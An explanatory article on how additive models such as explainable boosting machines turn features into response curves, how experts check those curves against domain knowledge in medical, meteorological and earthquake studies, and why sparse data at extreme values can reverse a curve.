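# Checking a transparent model's response curves against domain knowledge, and why sparse data can make them implausible

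## How an additive model turns each feature into a curve

An additive model makes a prediction by adding up separate contributions, one from each input feature. A model that predicts pneumonia deaths, for instance, might use a patient's age, temperature and breathing rate. The model has a function for each feature that turns the feature's value into a number, and the sum of these numbers is the prediction. Plotting one of these functions gives the feature's response curve, which papers also call a shape function, feature function or risk function.

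The curves make up all or nearly all of the model, so a specialist can check the model by looking at them. For example, a doctor knows roughly how the risk of dying from pneumonia should change with age, and an engineer knows that ground with water close to the surface is more likely to slide in an earthquake. Often most of a curve fits what the field knows but one stretch turns the wrong way, typically near the lowest or highest values, where the training data were sparse. That stretch may be due to chance in the sampling or to something missing from the data, though occasionally it reflects a real effect.

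Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced these models in the 1980s as generalized additive models (GAMs). Much of the recent work uses a descendant called the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds each curve from many small decision trees. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke compared ways of building curves from trees in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012), and *InterpretML* (2019) presented the EBM under its current name, with software to fit it.

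### The formula and its scale

Written out, the model is

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability of yes. On the right-hand side, b₀ is a constant called the intercept, and each fᵢ is the response curve of one feature. The pairwise terms fᵢⱼ cover interactions, where one feature's effect depends on the value of another. Each pairwise term has two inputs, so it appears as a heat map instead of a line. The terms on the right-hand side add up to the score.

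The link function g relates the score, which is the sum of the contributions and can be any number, to a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no outcomes, g is the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). A score s converts back to a probability of 1/(1+e⁻ˢ), so a score of 0 corresponds to 50%, −1 to about 27%, and −2 to about 12%.

Adding on this scale means multiplying the odds, and a contribution of +1 multiplies them by about 2.7. The same contribution therefore changes the probability by different amounts depending on the starting probability. Adding 0.35 raises one patient's probability from 50% to 58.7%, but another's from 10% to only 13.6%.

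*Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (Spielman and Zwolak, 2026) lists the common links for other kinds of outcome. For a continuous quantity the score can be the prediction itself, and for counts the usual choice is the logarithm. Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2025), in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*, use the logarithm for both the number and the size of claims. Each contribution then multiplies the prediction by a factor, as in insurers' traditional tariffs, so a contribution of 0.1 raises the expected number of claims by about 10.5%.

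### Bins, and where zero sits

An EBM's curve is a staircase because the software cuts each feature's range into intervals, called bins, and gives every value in a bin the same contribution. *EBM Internals*, a page of InterpretML's documentation, shows a toy model with three samples and two features, a country and a number. The number takes the values 7, 8 and 9, so the software places cut points at 7.5 and 8.5, and the three bins receive contributions of 42.28, 15.45 and −57.72. Fiji receives 84.55 and Peru −42.28, and the intercept is 450. For a sample from Fiji with the number 8, the prediction is 450 + 84.55 + 15.45 = 550.

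The plotted curve shows the exact values that go into this sum, so it is not an approximation of the model. The outermost bins have no outer edge, so in the toy model a value of 9 and a value of 900 both get −57.72. Real models have finer steps. InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* gives a default of up to 1,024 bins per feature, and 64 per feature in a pairwise term. By default, the software places the cuts so that each bin holds about the same number of samples, which makes bins wide where samples are scarce.

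In the toy example, the country contributions average zero over the three samples, two from Peru and one from Fiji, and so do the number contributions. This is because the software centres each curve after fitting, by subtracting the curve's average over the training data and adding that average to the intercept. Without centring, the curves would not be unique, because raising a curve by 3 everywhere and lowering the intercept by 3 would change the plot but leave the predictions the same.

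Each curve is centred, so its zero line marks the average contribution in the training set, not safety or the absence of an effect. An age curve that is at zero for 70-year-olds would have a different value at that age if the training patients had been younger. Centring does not change the difference in height between two points on the curve, so that difference is usually more useful than the height of either point.

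### How small trees add up to a curve

For example, in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) trained an EBM on data from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake in New Zealand. Lateral spreading is the sideways slide of ground when shaking makes water-soaked soil behave like a liquid. Of the 7,291 sites in their dataset, 3,055 moved by more than 0.3 m and count as positive cases. The model uses five features: groundwater depth, peak ground acceleration (how hard the ground shook), elevation, distance to the nearest river, and slope.

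The model starts by giving every site the same score, the log-odds of the overall share of yes cases. Using the full dataset's proportions, that share is 41.9% and the score is about −0.33. Each site's residual is its actual outcome (1 if it spread, 0 if it did not) minus the predicted share, which gives 0.581 for a site that spread and −0.419 for one that did not.

Next, the algorithm fits a very small decision tree to those residuals using one feature, such as groundwater depth. Hsiao and colleagues allowed each tree at most three leaves, so a tree can split the range of depths in one or two places and assign one number to each piece. If sites with water less than 2 m down spread more often than the constant predicts, and the others less often, the tree would split at 2 m and assign a positive number to the shallow side and a negative number to the deep side.

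The algorithm then adds a small fraction of this tree, here 1%, to the model's score. It recomputes the residuals, fits another small tree using the next feature, and adds 1% of that. After going through all five features this way, it starts again with the first. Hsiao and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 of these cycles, stopping early if predictions on held-out data failed to improve for 50 rounds.

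The steps are tiny because, if the first feature could correct everything at once, it would also absorb whatever it shares with the others. Elevation and distance to a river overlap, for example, since low ground tends to be near water. With steps of 1%, the order of the features hardly matters, and overlapping features split what either could explain.

The finished model may contain thousands of trees, but each uses a single feature. The trees that use groundwater depth can therefore be added into a single step function of that depth, with no loss of information. Ordinary boosted trees mix several features within a tree, so they can't be added into one curve per feature.

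After fitting the single-feature curves, the algorithm ranks the possible pairs of features by how much of the remaining residuals each pair could explain. Caruana (2020), in tutorial slides, describes freezing the finished curves at this point and then running the same cycling procedure on the chosen pairs. The user decides how many pairs to keep. The Christchurch model has five features and includes all ten possible pairs. A pneumonia model by Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, has 46 features, and the team kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs.

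Pairwise terms make the curves somewhat harder to interpret. Krúpová and colleagues point out that there is more than one way to divide an effect between a curve and a pairwise term, and that adding pairwise terms to the model can change a feature's own curve. If a feature also appears in a heat map, its curve shows only part of its contribution.

Strict cycling is no longer the default. Since February 2024, according to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the software has mixed in greedy steps, which favour the features likely to bring the most improvement, and some initial rounds of smoothing. This may change the curves, according to the same page. Hsiao and colleagues used the last version before the switch. Additive models can also be built without trees. Early ones used splines, which are smooth curves joined from polynomial pieces, and neural additive models train a small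 neural network for each feature.

### Averaging over repeated fits

A single run depends on which samples are in the training set. To reduce this dependence, the software repeats the entire fit on random subsamples, 14 times by default, and plots the average curve. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) explains that averaging makes the curves smoother and that the differences between runs provide a confidence band around them. Caruana and colleagues averaged 100 runs for the pneumonia model and drew the band one standard deviation to either side. The band shows how much a curve varies with the choice of samples, but an error common to all the subsamples will not widen it.

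### One prediction, worked through

Hsiao and colleagues give a hypothetical model with two features and one pairwise term, and set the intercept to 0 for simplicity. For a case with x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 0.5, the first curve gives −0.36, the second gives 0.13, and the heat map gives 0.25. So the score is

0 − 0.36 + 0.13 + 0.25 = 0.02

and the probability is 1/(1+e⁻⁰·⁰²), or 50.5%. That is just over one half, so the model predicts yes. (The paper prints −0.02 and 49.5% for the same inputs. This is a slip in the addition, and it puts the example in the wrong class.)

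Every part of the result can be traced to its source in the model. Without the pairwise term, the score would be −0.23 and the probability 44.3%, so the combination of the two values pushes this case over the threshold. Anyone who doubts the prediction can check the heat map at those two values.

### Reading a plot

The age curve in the pneumonia model is a good one to practise reading. Its horizontal axis shows age, from 18 to 106 years, and its vertical axis shows age's contribution to the log-odds of dying.

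The curve's height is about −0.27 below age 50, crosses zero around 70, and reaches +0.35 by 86. The gap between a patient of 40 and one of 86 is 0.62, so the older patient's odds of dying are about 1.9 times the younger one's, with everything else equal and leaving the pairwise terms aside.

The slope shows where the contribution changes, and specialists usually have an opinion about its direction. Here the curve is flat until 50, climbs slowly to 66, then steeply to 90, and levels off. A flat stretch means the trees rarely found a useful split there. The risk may be constant over that range, or there may have been too few patients to detect a change.

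Caruana and colleagues noticed two small jumps in the curve, at ages 67 and 86. The band around the curve is fairly narrow at 67 and wider at 86, so the jump at 67 is more likely to be real. Beneath the curve, they plotted the distribution of patients' ages. Most patients were between 60 and 90, and very few were 95 or older. Without these counts, readers could not tell which parts of the curve are based on many patients and which on few, because the line looks equally solid throughout.

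The vertical scale matters too. In a second model by the same team, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, the age curve never rises above about +0.03, but its peaks and dips still look large when it is plotted on its own axes.

### A contribution is not a causal effect

Lou and colleagues generated 10,000 data points from an equation they wrote, a sum of six simple functions (including a square, a logarithm and a sine wave) plus noise. The fitted curves recovered the six functions. In this case, each curve shows what changing its feature would do, because the researchers used those functions to generate the data.

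A response curve shows one feature's contribution to the model's score, given the other features in that model. Fitting adjusts each curve only for those other features, so adding or removing a related feature may change the curve's shape even though nothing in the world has changed.

Caruana and colleagues' readmission model gave one patient a 93% probability of returning to hospital. The six largest contributions all came from drugs, including etoposide, an anticancer drug, and mesna, which is given with chemotherapy. Together they add about 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 4.7. The doses suggest a cancer that is responding badly to treatment, and the cancer makes a return likely, so withholding the drugs would not be expected to keep the patient out of hospital. Caruana and colleagues write that "the model is not causal" and leave the causes to human experts.

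Domain knowledge is mostly about causes. An engineer who expects shallow groundwater to raise the risk of spreading is thinking about what water does to soil, whereas the curve shows which sites in one dataset moved, after adjustment for four other measurements. The two often agree, but when they do not, the engineer may be right about the soil and the curve may still summarize the sites accurately.

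## How specialists compare a learned curve with what is known

When a curve turns the wrong way, the plot alone does not show why, and people can easily think of reasons for a shape once they have seen it. The comparison therefore works best if specialists state the shape they expect before anyone sees the curve.

The specialists first write down the shape they expect each feature's curve to have and how confident they are in that expectation. They then review every curve, including those that look fine, with the sample counts plotted underneath, and record each place where it differs from what they expected. For each mismatch, they examine the patients, sites or images in the training data that produced it. They decide whether to keep, change or drop the curve only after this check.

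### How firm the expectation is

Specialists sometimes know only the direction of an effect, and sometimes also where the curve's lowest point lies or how large the effect should be. The more they know, the more kinds of mismatch they can spot.

| What the field knows | Example | What counts as a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing definite | How much a patient's carbon dioxide level varied over the last day | Nothing does, so nobody can check the curve |
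| Direction only | The deeper the coma, the higher the risk of death | A clear stretch that runs the other way |
| U-shape | Risk is lowest at normal body temperature | A lowest point elsewhere, or an arm that turns back down |
| Saturation | Beyond some depth, groundwater stops mattering at the surface | A curve that keeps moving where it should be flat |
| Threshold | The tallest storm clouds have tops colder than 250 K | A positive contribution on the warm side |
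| Size | Earlier studies put a number on the effect | The right direction, but several times too steep |

*Supplementary Material for Neural Additive Models* compares 16 curves from a model of deaths in intensive care with medical knowledge, one at a time, and most fit. The risk of death fell steadily as the coma score rose (a high score means a lighter coma), and it was lowest at heart rates between 60 and 80. The risk also rose as body temperature moved above or below normal, but the curve wobbled among the coldest patients. The researchers could not tell whether the wobble came from chance, a fault in the data or a real effect.

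The right expectation also depends on which patients are being compared. In the same model, patients with AIDS had a lower risk of dying than patients without it. Doctors would rightly expect AIDS to raise the risk of death in the general population, but everyone in this dataset was ill enough for intensive care. Doctors told the researchers that the curve was probably correct, because AIDS is fairly treatable compared with the other conditions that put people in intensive care.

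When specialists know little about a feature's effect, leaving its curve alone may be wiser. Hsiao and colleagues corrected curves in their earthquake model only for features with physics that engineers understand.

### Inspecting 85 functions in Münster

In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (2022), Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues had physicians inspect an entire EBM before using it. Such checks seem to be uncommon. The team cites a review of 42 studies of explainable AI on health records. Nine of the studies used transparent models, and only three reported that human experts had confirmed the results.

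The model predicts whether a patient leaving intensive care at the University Hospital Münster, in Germany, will return to intensive or intermediate care, or die, within three days. The data cover 15,589 stays from 2006 to 2019, and 891 (5.7%) had that outcome. From 169 variables the team computed 1,423 features, such as the lowest body temperature in the last day or the trend in calcium over three days. That was too many curves to read carefully, so they kept the 80 most important ones and added five pairwise terms. They also set a minimum of 200 stays per bin to reduce the fluctuation that small bins produce.

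Three people did the inspection together: a senior physician from the intensive care units, a senior physician responsible for the department's data systems, and the model's developer. They did not write down an expected shape for each feature. Instead, they agreed in advance on four problems that could justify removing a function:

- it reproduces a disparity in health care that nobody should perpetuate;
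- it contains an artefact of how the hospital produced the data;
- it contradicts medical knowledge;
- nobody can work out what its effect means.

For each function, they agreed on what the plot showed, then whether any of the four problems applied, and then whether the problem was bad enough to remove the function. The inspection took four hours, about three minutes per function.

They found no problem with 52 of the 85 functions. Of the other 33, they kept 15 and removed 18. The most common complaint was that a function made no sense to them (17 flagged, 10 removed), followed by contradictions of medical knowledge (13 flagged, 6 removed) and data artefacts (8 flagged, 6 removed). Some functions had more than one problem, and none showed a health care disparity.

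The most convincing removals are of curves that reflected artefacts in the data. Five of the curves used partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot. One of them assigned a lower risk to patients whose highest value in three days lay between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. The team used the sample counts to trace this dip to the way the hospital had tested heart surgery patients before it changed its measuring procedure in 2019. The curve accurately reflected the old procedure but was useless for new patients. According to the team, nobody had raised the problem before the inspection.

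The contradictions are less clear-cut. For hematocrit, the share of blood volume that red cells take up, doctors expect the risk to rise as it falls. The curve instead showed higher risk between about 24.9% and 28.5% than on either side. The paper presents this curve as one the team removed, along with a curve for the variation in carbon dioxide pressure that nobody could interpret. But its full list of the 85 functions marks both as kept.

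All five pairwise terms were removed, although they ranked as the five most important functions in the model. The physicians could read the heat maps but could not interpret them clinically. Few doctors have an expectation about the combined effect of age and variability in a patient's acid–base balance.

### What the inspectors did with sparse regions

Most functions showed at least one of the four problems to some degree, so the team removed a function only if the problem was clear and affected a considerable share of patients. They often ignored small peaks and drops in regions with few patients. Extreme values often had risks that nobody could explain, and the team often ignored those too, because few patients had such values or the values were probably recording errors.

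This is a sensible way to spend four hours, but it made the inspection weakest in the tails. A strange value at the far end of an otherwise reasonable curve stayed in the model and will affect the score of the next patient with such a measurement, who may well be one of the sickest.

Several other things made the tails hard to judge. The physicians had little intuition for values outside the usual range. Features built from a minimum or maximum were more prone to outliers. Bins had different widths, so the counts under the curve were hard to read, and some bins were so wide that they mixed normal and abnormal values. Requiring at least 200 stays per bin probably made this mixing worse, because a rare abnormal value has to share a bin with more common ones.

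### Accuracy before and after

Hegselmann and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out data in two ways. The area under the precision-recall curve is high if the patients with the highest predicted risks come back, and guessing would score about 0.06 here. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who came back above a random one who did not, so guessing scores 0.5.

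| Version of the model | Precision-recall area | ROC area |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,423 curves | 0.151 | 0.652 |
| The 80 most important curves | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| The same 80 plus five pairwise terms | 0.113 | 0.646 |
| The 67 curves left after inspection | 0.119 | 0.680 |

The model performed better after inspection than the version the physicians inspected, as the team concludes, but removing the pairwise terms would have been enough to achieve this, because adding them had lowered both figures. The other 13 removals took the model from the second row to the fourth. They lowered the first measure by 0.011 and barely lowered the second, while the figures vary by about 0.02 from one data split to another. So the physicians could remove 13 curves they distrusted with little or no loss in performance, but there is no sign that the model predicted better without them. That is a little surprising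 for the five clotting curves, since the held-out stays came from the end of the study period, around the time the new procedure arrived.

The final model did about as well as gradient-boosted trees using all 1,423 features (0.123 and 0.665), and better than logistic regression (0.092 and 0.587) or the hospital's existing severity score (0.084 and 0.607).

Hegselmann and colleagues then used 19,108 stays from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a hospital in Boston. They could reproduce 66 of the 67 features. The EBM scored 0.221 and 0.760, against 0.232 and 0.772 for boosted trees. Because they retrained both models on the Boston data, this tested the chosen features and the method, but not the curves that the physicians had approved in Münster.

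### A spike in a storm-cloud model

Rechecking the cases behind a mismatch can overturn a plausible explanation for it. This happened to Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025, *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*), who built an EBM to find overshooting tops in satellite images. Overshooting tops are domes of cloud that a strong updraft pushes through the flat top, or anvil, of a thunderstorm. They are associated with hail, tornadoes and heavy rain.

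The team first wrote down how a human analyst recognizes an overshooting top. It is higher than the surrounding anvil and therefore colder, its surface is bumpy while the anvil's is smooth, and it is usually bright in daylight. They turned these clues into three features for each 2 km pixel: infrared temperature, texture and brightness.

The fitted brightness curve mostly matched the third clue. Dark pixels lowered the score and bright ones raised it, except for a spike at the dark end. The team first thought the spike might reflect the shadows that overshooting tops cast on the anvil, which analysts use to find the tops.

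To check, they coloured in every pixel in a satellite image whose brightness fell within the spike. The coloured pixels lay on small, low clouds and on darker regions. The team then looked through many of the training scenes and never found those brightness values inside an anvil, where a shadow from an overshooting top would fall. They flattened the spike to the lowest value on the curve. (The model had in fact learned something about shadows, but in its pairwise terms.)

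Mitchell and colleagues also edited the texture curve, which originally made a positive contribution for any amount of texture. They stretched it so that the roughest clouds counted for more, and shifted it down so that slight roughness counted against a detection.

They report the combined effect of both edits. Recall, the share of labelled pixels that the model found, rose from 0.070 to 0.144. Precision, the share of its detections that matched a label, fell from 0.519 to 0.487. Correct detections rose from 14,959 to 30,755 pixels, and false alarms rose from 13,891 to 32,424.

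Flattening the spike could only lower scores and so remove detections, but total detections more than doubled. The increase must therefore come from the texture edit, so these figures give little information about the spike.

The labels are a bigger difficulty because they mark convection, meaning rising, storm-producing air, rather than overshooting tops specifically. The team took them from a weather radar system because outlining overshooting tops by hand is laborious. Every overshooting top involves convection, but most convection has no overshooting top. In the team's example, 30 of a scene's 100 labelled pixels are overshooting tops, so a perfect detector would have a recall of 0.30. The labels also do not line up exactly with the cloud tops, so some correct detections count as false alarms. Higher recall might therefore mean that the edited model finds more overshooting tops, or just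 that it finds more convection. Finding out which would require hand-labelled images, which the team names as the next step.

The mismatch in labels also affects how the curves are read. The model learned to predict convection, but the specialists compared its curves with what they knew about overshooting tops, so a stretch that looks wrong to them may be right for convection.

Mitchell and colleagues also found that too much fine-tuning made the model worse. They advise using only the training data for the first round of edits, so that the validation data can still be used to check for bad edits. They also advise against ever making a major change because of a single image.

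### Explanations that come too easily

The shadow explanation was wrong, but it fitted the physics and came from people who knew the subject, so it might have been accepted without the images.

The physicians in Münster noticed the same danger in their own discussions. They tended to construct an explanation for each curve, even though evidence for one explanation over another was very hard to find. When a curve was hard to interpret, they also tended to trust that the algorithm had found something useful and leave it in. Both habits favour keeping a curve. The age curve, for instance, stayed in the model even though nobody could explain its peak at 60.

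Hegselmann and colleagues expect that different inspectors would often make different decisions, but they could not measure this because one group made all the decisions jointly. They suggest that a clear application for the model would allow more specific rules, and that before training starts, clinicians could choose features they understand.

*Supplementary Material for Neural Additive Models* has the same weakness. It attributes a drop in the risk of death when bilirubin, a breakdown product of red blood cells, goes above 50 to dialysis and other critical care. It gives dialysis as the likely reason for a similar drop at high urea, and says that small falls in risk after blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225 are probably where doctors begin stronger treatment. These explanations are plausible, but the paper cites no treatment records to support them. It lists a dip in the bilirubin curve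 near 35, and another at a carbon dioxide level of 37, as needing further investigation. These dips seem to differ from the other drops mainly in that no one had thought of a reason for them.

One explanation in the same supplement is much stronger. The curve for a measure of how well oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood drops suddenly at 332. Most patients never had this measurement, and the researchers had replaced the missing values with the average, which was 332. This explains why the drop is at exactly that value, and anyone with the data can confirm it by counting the filled-in values. An explanation such as "doctors probably start treatment around there" would have fitted a drop at almost any high value.

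Experts can make the opposite mistake and throw out a real discovery because it contradicts what they know. The AIDS curve could easily have been rejected for this reason. In Münster, six functions were removed at least partly because they contradicted medical knowledge, and the paper does not report whether the same patterns appeared in other patients. The Boston data could have been used to check this, at least for features that both hospitals record. A strange shape that reappeared in a second hospital, with different staff and equipment, would have deserved another look.

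### Language models as readers of curves

Several groups have tried using a language model to inspect the curves, because it is trained on a great deal of medical text and can go through 85 plots without fatigue. Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, gave GPT-4 the curves of a pneumonia model as text. An EBM's curve is a step function, so a list of intervals with their contributions and confidence bands describes it exactly. GPT-4 summarized each curve separately, then combined the summaries into an account of the whole model. The researchers also instructed it to alert the user to anything abnormal.

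It could look up values and describe trends. Its first comment on the curve for albumin, a blood protein, was that the graph included negative levels, which no patient can have. This was useful to point out, and a tired human might miss it.

GPT-4 also made a mistake when asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old. It correctly found age's contribution, 0.29, but converted it into a 57.2% probability of dying, which Lengerich and colleagues call correct. Because 0.29 is only part of the full score, it multiplies the odds by about 1.3 and doesn't give a probability by itself.

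Earlier work used statistical tests that experts designed for each type of suspicious pattern. These tests cover fewer patterns than a language model asked to find surprises, but they give some control over the number of false alarms, which the language model does not. *Data science with LLMs and interpretable models* (2024) extended the language-model approach to critiquing models and suggesting hypotheses about the underlying process. Neither paper's examples show how often a flagged surprise is a real fault.

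Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, measured this by planting faults. They trained eight models, two of them EBMs, on data from a large stroke trial and made 24 copies with one fault each: a reversed risk factor, an abrupt step with no medical basis, or a predicted risk that was too low for one group of patients. GPT-6 Astra then audited every model three times without knowing which had faults. It could only submit made-up patients and get predictions back, not see the curves, but such queries are enough to reconstruct a curve point by point.

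GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the same model, where the reversed factor had a smaller effect than any other reversed factor, 0.29 in log-odds. Liu and Yang also wrote a script to find the faults. It found all 24, but they wrote it knowing what kinds of fault to look for and which risk factors are medically established. GPT-6 Astra's instructions named the three kinds of problem, but it had no list of established risk factors.

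Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of those were real steps that were too small to matter, but 15% of the 1,089 were not in the model. EBMs drew the most complaints, an average of 22.5 per run compared with 1.5 for logistic regression, because their curves are made of steps.

Complaints that a factor ran in the wrong direction most resemble what a specialist does with a curve, and they were especially unreliable. Only 22 of the 113 checkable ones passed, and at least 21 of those were the planted reversals. Another 62 described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. The order of the list did help. GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 cases and listed it first in 68 of them. But it also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted fault, so the presence of a first item is weak evidence that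 a model has a fault.

Liu and Yang also tested whether surprising relationships held up in patients who joined the trial later. From the eight clean models, GPT-6 Astra collected 601 relationships that were not established medical knowledge. Of these, 11% held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. A relationship held up if a regression on the later patients gave the same direction with a 95% interval that excluded zero, so some weak but real effects will have failed. A specialist who accepted every surprise in these models would mostly have accepted noise.

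Rejecting all the relationships would have lost some real effects, and a simple check separated these from the rest fairly well. When Liu and Yang first ran the same regression on the training data, 103 of the 601 relationships passed, and a third of those held up in the later patients. The language model's own estimates only weakly predicted which relationships would hold. The model also added little to ordinary statistics, since a plain regression scan had already found 16 of its 19 distinct relationships that passed both checks.

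## Why few samples at extreme values can reverse a curve

Many of the surprising relationships that did not hold among the later stroke patients were probably noise. A curve is noisiest where it is based on few samples, and the sample counts alone are enough to estimate roughly how large the noise is and how often it will make the curve slope the wrong way.

### How far off a single bin can be

Suppose a bin holds n cases, each with the same true probability p of a yes. The observed share of yes cases will miss p by a typical amount, its standard error, of √(p(1−p)/n). Response curves use log-odds, so this error needs converting. A small change in probability near p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1−p)) times as much, and multiplying the two gives

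standard error of the log-odds ≈ √(1 / (n p (1−p)))

Statisticians call this conversion the delta method. *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses* uses it to combine proportions from surveys in different countries.

If the true rate is 50%, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is about 0.045 with 2,000 cases and 0.45 with 20. With 20 cases, the estimated rate is 39% if it is one standard error too low and 61% if it is one standard error too high.

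The standard error depends on the outcome rate p as well as the number of stays n, so rare outcomes need larger bins. At the Münster model's outcome rate of 5.7%, a bin of 200 stays, the model's minimum, gives a standard error of about 0.31. A bin of 43 stays would give the same error if half the patients came back.

The log-odds formula gives minus infinity when a bin is so small that it contains no yes cases. *Arcsine-based transformations for meta-analysis of proportions* explains that analysts therefore have to adjust the count before they can use it. The survey analysis kept every proportion between 1/N and 1−1/N, where N is the sample size, but it rarely needed this rule except in small groups.

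Fitting adjusts for the other features and blends neighbouring bins to some extent, so a response curve differs from the raw log-odds of each bin. But the formula gives the right scale for the error.

### Two bins in the wrong order

Two neighbouring bins near the end of a curve might have true rates of 40% and 50%, a rise of 0.41 in log-odds. With 20 cases in each bin, the standard errors of the estimated log-odds are 0.46 and 0.45, and the standard error of their difference is √(0.46² + 0.45²), or about 0.64. This is larger than the rise, so the estimates come out in the wrong order about 26% of the time.

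That figure comes from approximating the errors with a bell curve. Going through every possible pair of counts instead gives a 21% chance of the wrong order and a 10% chance of a tie. The bell curve in effect counts half of the ties as the wrong order.

This can happen at either end of each feature's curve, so a model with five features has ten places where it could occur. The last column of the table assumes ten independent pairs of bins like this one.

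| Cases in each bin | Chance that one pair is in the wrong order | Chance of at least one reversal in ten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26% | 95% |
| 50 | 16% | 82% |
| 100 | 8% | 56% |
| 200 | 2% | 20% |
| 2,000 | About 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in a billion |

So with 20 cases per bin, a model with no reversals would be surprising. (Leaving out ties lowers the 95% to about 91%.) Bringing the chance of a reversal in a given pair below 5% takes around 135 cases per bin.

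Narrower bins make reversals more common. Cutting every bin in half leaves each new bin with half the cases and makes the true difference between neighbours about half as large. For the bins with 200 cases, this raises the chance of a reversal from 2% to about 24%. These extra reversals are smaller, though, and many would be hard to see on a plot.

### Why the ends suffer more than the middle

An EBM's bins normally hold about equal numbers of samples, even at the ends of a curve, but all of them can hold very few. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, trained an EBM with four features on 5,832 sites from the Christchurch earthquake. The model's four curves had 4,043 bins in total, with fewer than six sites per bin on average. The curve for ground shaking had 272 segments that ran against the expected direction.

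The middle of a curve is fairly reliable because a stretch wide enough to interest a specialist may cover dozens of bins and hundreds of cases, whose errors largely cancel. Near the end, a stretch of the same width may hold only a few cases, so their errors are less likely to cancel.

The last bin also has neighbours on only one side. If a fitting method averages each bin with the bins next to it, the standard error shrinks by a factor of 1.7 for a middle bin, which draws on three bins, but only 1.4 for the last bin, which draws on two. No data further out can reveal a wrong value in the last bin, and the model applies that value to every future case beyond the edge.

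### Shallow groundwater in Christchurch

The earthquake model by Hsiao and colleagues has a tail like this. It uses data from more than 7,300 observations of one earthquake in one geological setting (Durante and Rathje, 2021, *An exploration of the use of machine learning to predict lateral spreading*). The displacements come from comparing images taken before and after the earthquake. The cut-off for lateral spreading is 0.3 m because smaller measured movements are statistically indistinguishable from none (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2024, *Explainable AI models for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral spreading*).

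Groundwater depth comes from a map of the water surface at the time of the earthquake. It ranges from 0.37 to 6.05 m, but only 117 of the 6,505 sites in the 2024 study had groundwater deeper than 3.70 m. About 40% of the range therefore held less than 2% of the sites.

Engineers expect the risk to fall as groundwater gets deeper, because shallow water leaves a thicker layer of soil that can liquefy. The EBM's groundwater curve follows this trend overall. But below 0.7 m, where the risk should be highest, the curve is negative and lowers the predicted risk. (The team also distrusted a stretch between 1.0 and 1.5 m.)

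Of the 7,291 sites, 42% spread. Hsiao and colleagues used 70% of all the sites for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They found 21 training sites with groundwater shallower than 0.7 m, and only 2 of those had spread. Spreading sites were similarly scarce where shallow groundwater coincided with strong shaking.

### Why training left the dip in place

Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all the training cases. For yes-or-no outcomes, the loss for each case is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The 21 shallow sites are 0.4% of about 5,100 training sites, so they have very little influence on the average.

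Suppose the model predicted a 60% chance of spreading for all 21 sites, roughly what an engineer might expect, instead of the 9.5% that matches their outcomes. The average loss over the whole training set would rise by only 0.0023. For comparison, a model that predicts the overall rate for every site has an average loss of 0.68.

This difference is small, but it favours the dip. Most shallow sites in the training data did not spread, so lowering their predicted risk reduces the loss. Only new data could show that the dip is a mistake, and the validation set has few shallow sites, only four or five if they are as common there as in the training set.

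Early stopping doesn't help much either. It ends training for the whole model at once, based on the average loss over all validation sites, so it cannot stop training the groundwater curve below 0.7 m while the rest continues.

Accuracy is even less sensitive. Getting every shallow site wrong instead of right would lower test accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points, while chance alone moves it by about 1.2 points in a test set of this size. *Incorporating Shape Knowledge into Regression Models* (2024) notes more generally that error measured on a dataset cannot show how a model performs where the dataset has little or no data.

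Kumar tested boosted trees trained on the Christchurch data by writing down rules that a sensible model should obey and using a solver to search all possible inputs for violations. One rule was that the model should not predict spreading at sites more than 2.5 km from the river with shaking below 0.35 g. Only four observations fit that description, and none showed spreading. Yet the model, which was 82.5% accurate overall, predicted a 54% chance of spreading at one such input. Checking 1.6 billion evenly spaced inputs had found no violation, because the region where the rule failed was so narrow.

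Whether penalizing large contributions helps depends on the penalty. The additive model in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) penalizes the height of each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the samples. The bin's part of the average loss has the same weight, so the penalty pulls a bin of 21 cases towards zero no harder, relative to its data, than a bin of 2,100, although the smaller bin is far less reliable.

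### Could chance explain 2 in 21?

Hsiao and colleagues think the model probably learned the dip from biased training data, in which so few of the shallow sites spread that the model linked shallow groundwater to lower risk. This doesn't explain why so few of those sites spread.

If the 21 sites were independent and each had the overall 42% chance of spreading, about nine would have spread. The probability of two or fewer is

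0.58²¹ + 21 × 0.42 × 0.58²⁰ + 210 × 0.42² × 0.58¹⁹ ≈ 0.0014

or about 0.14%. (The standard-error formula is too rough for a bin like this. It gives 0.44 with the overall rate and 0.74 with the observed one.)

Even 42% may be too low a rate to test against, because if engineers are right about shallow groundwater, these sites should have spread more often than average. At a true rate of 60%, the probability that two or fewer of them would spread is about two in a million.

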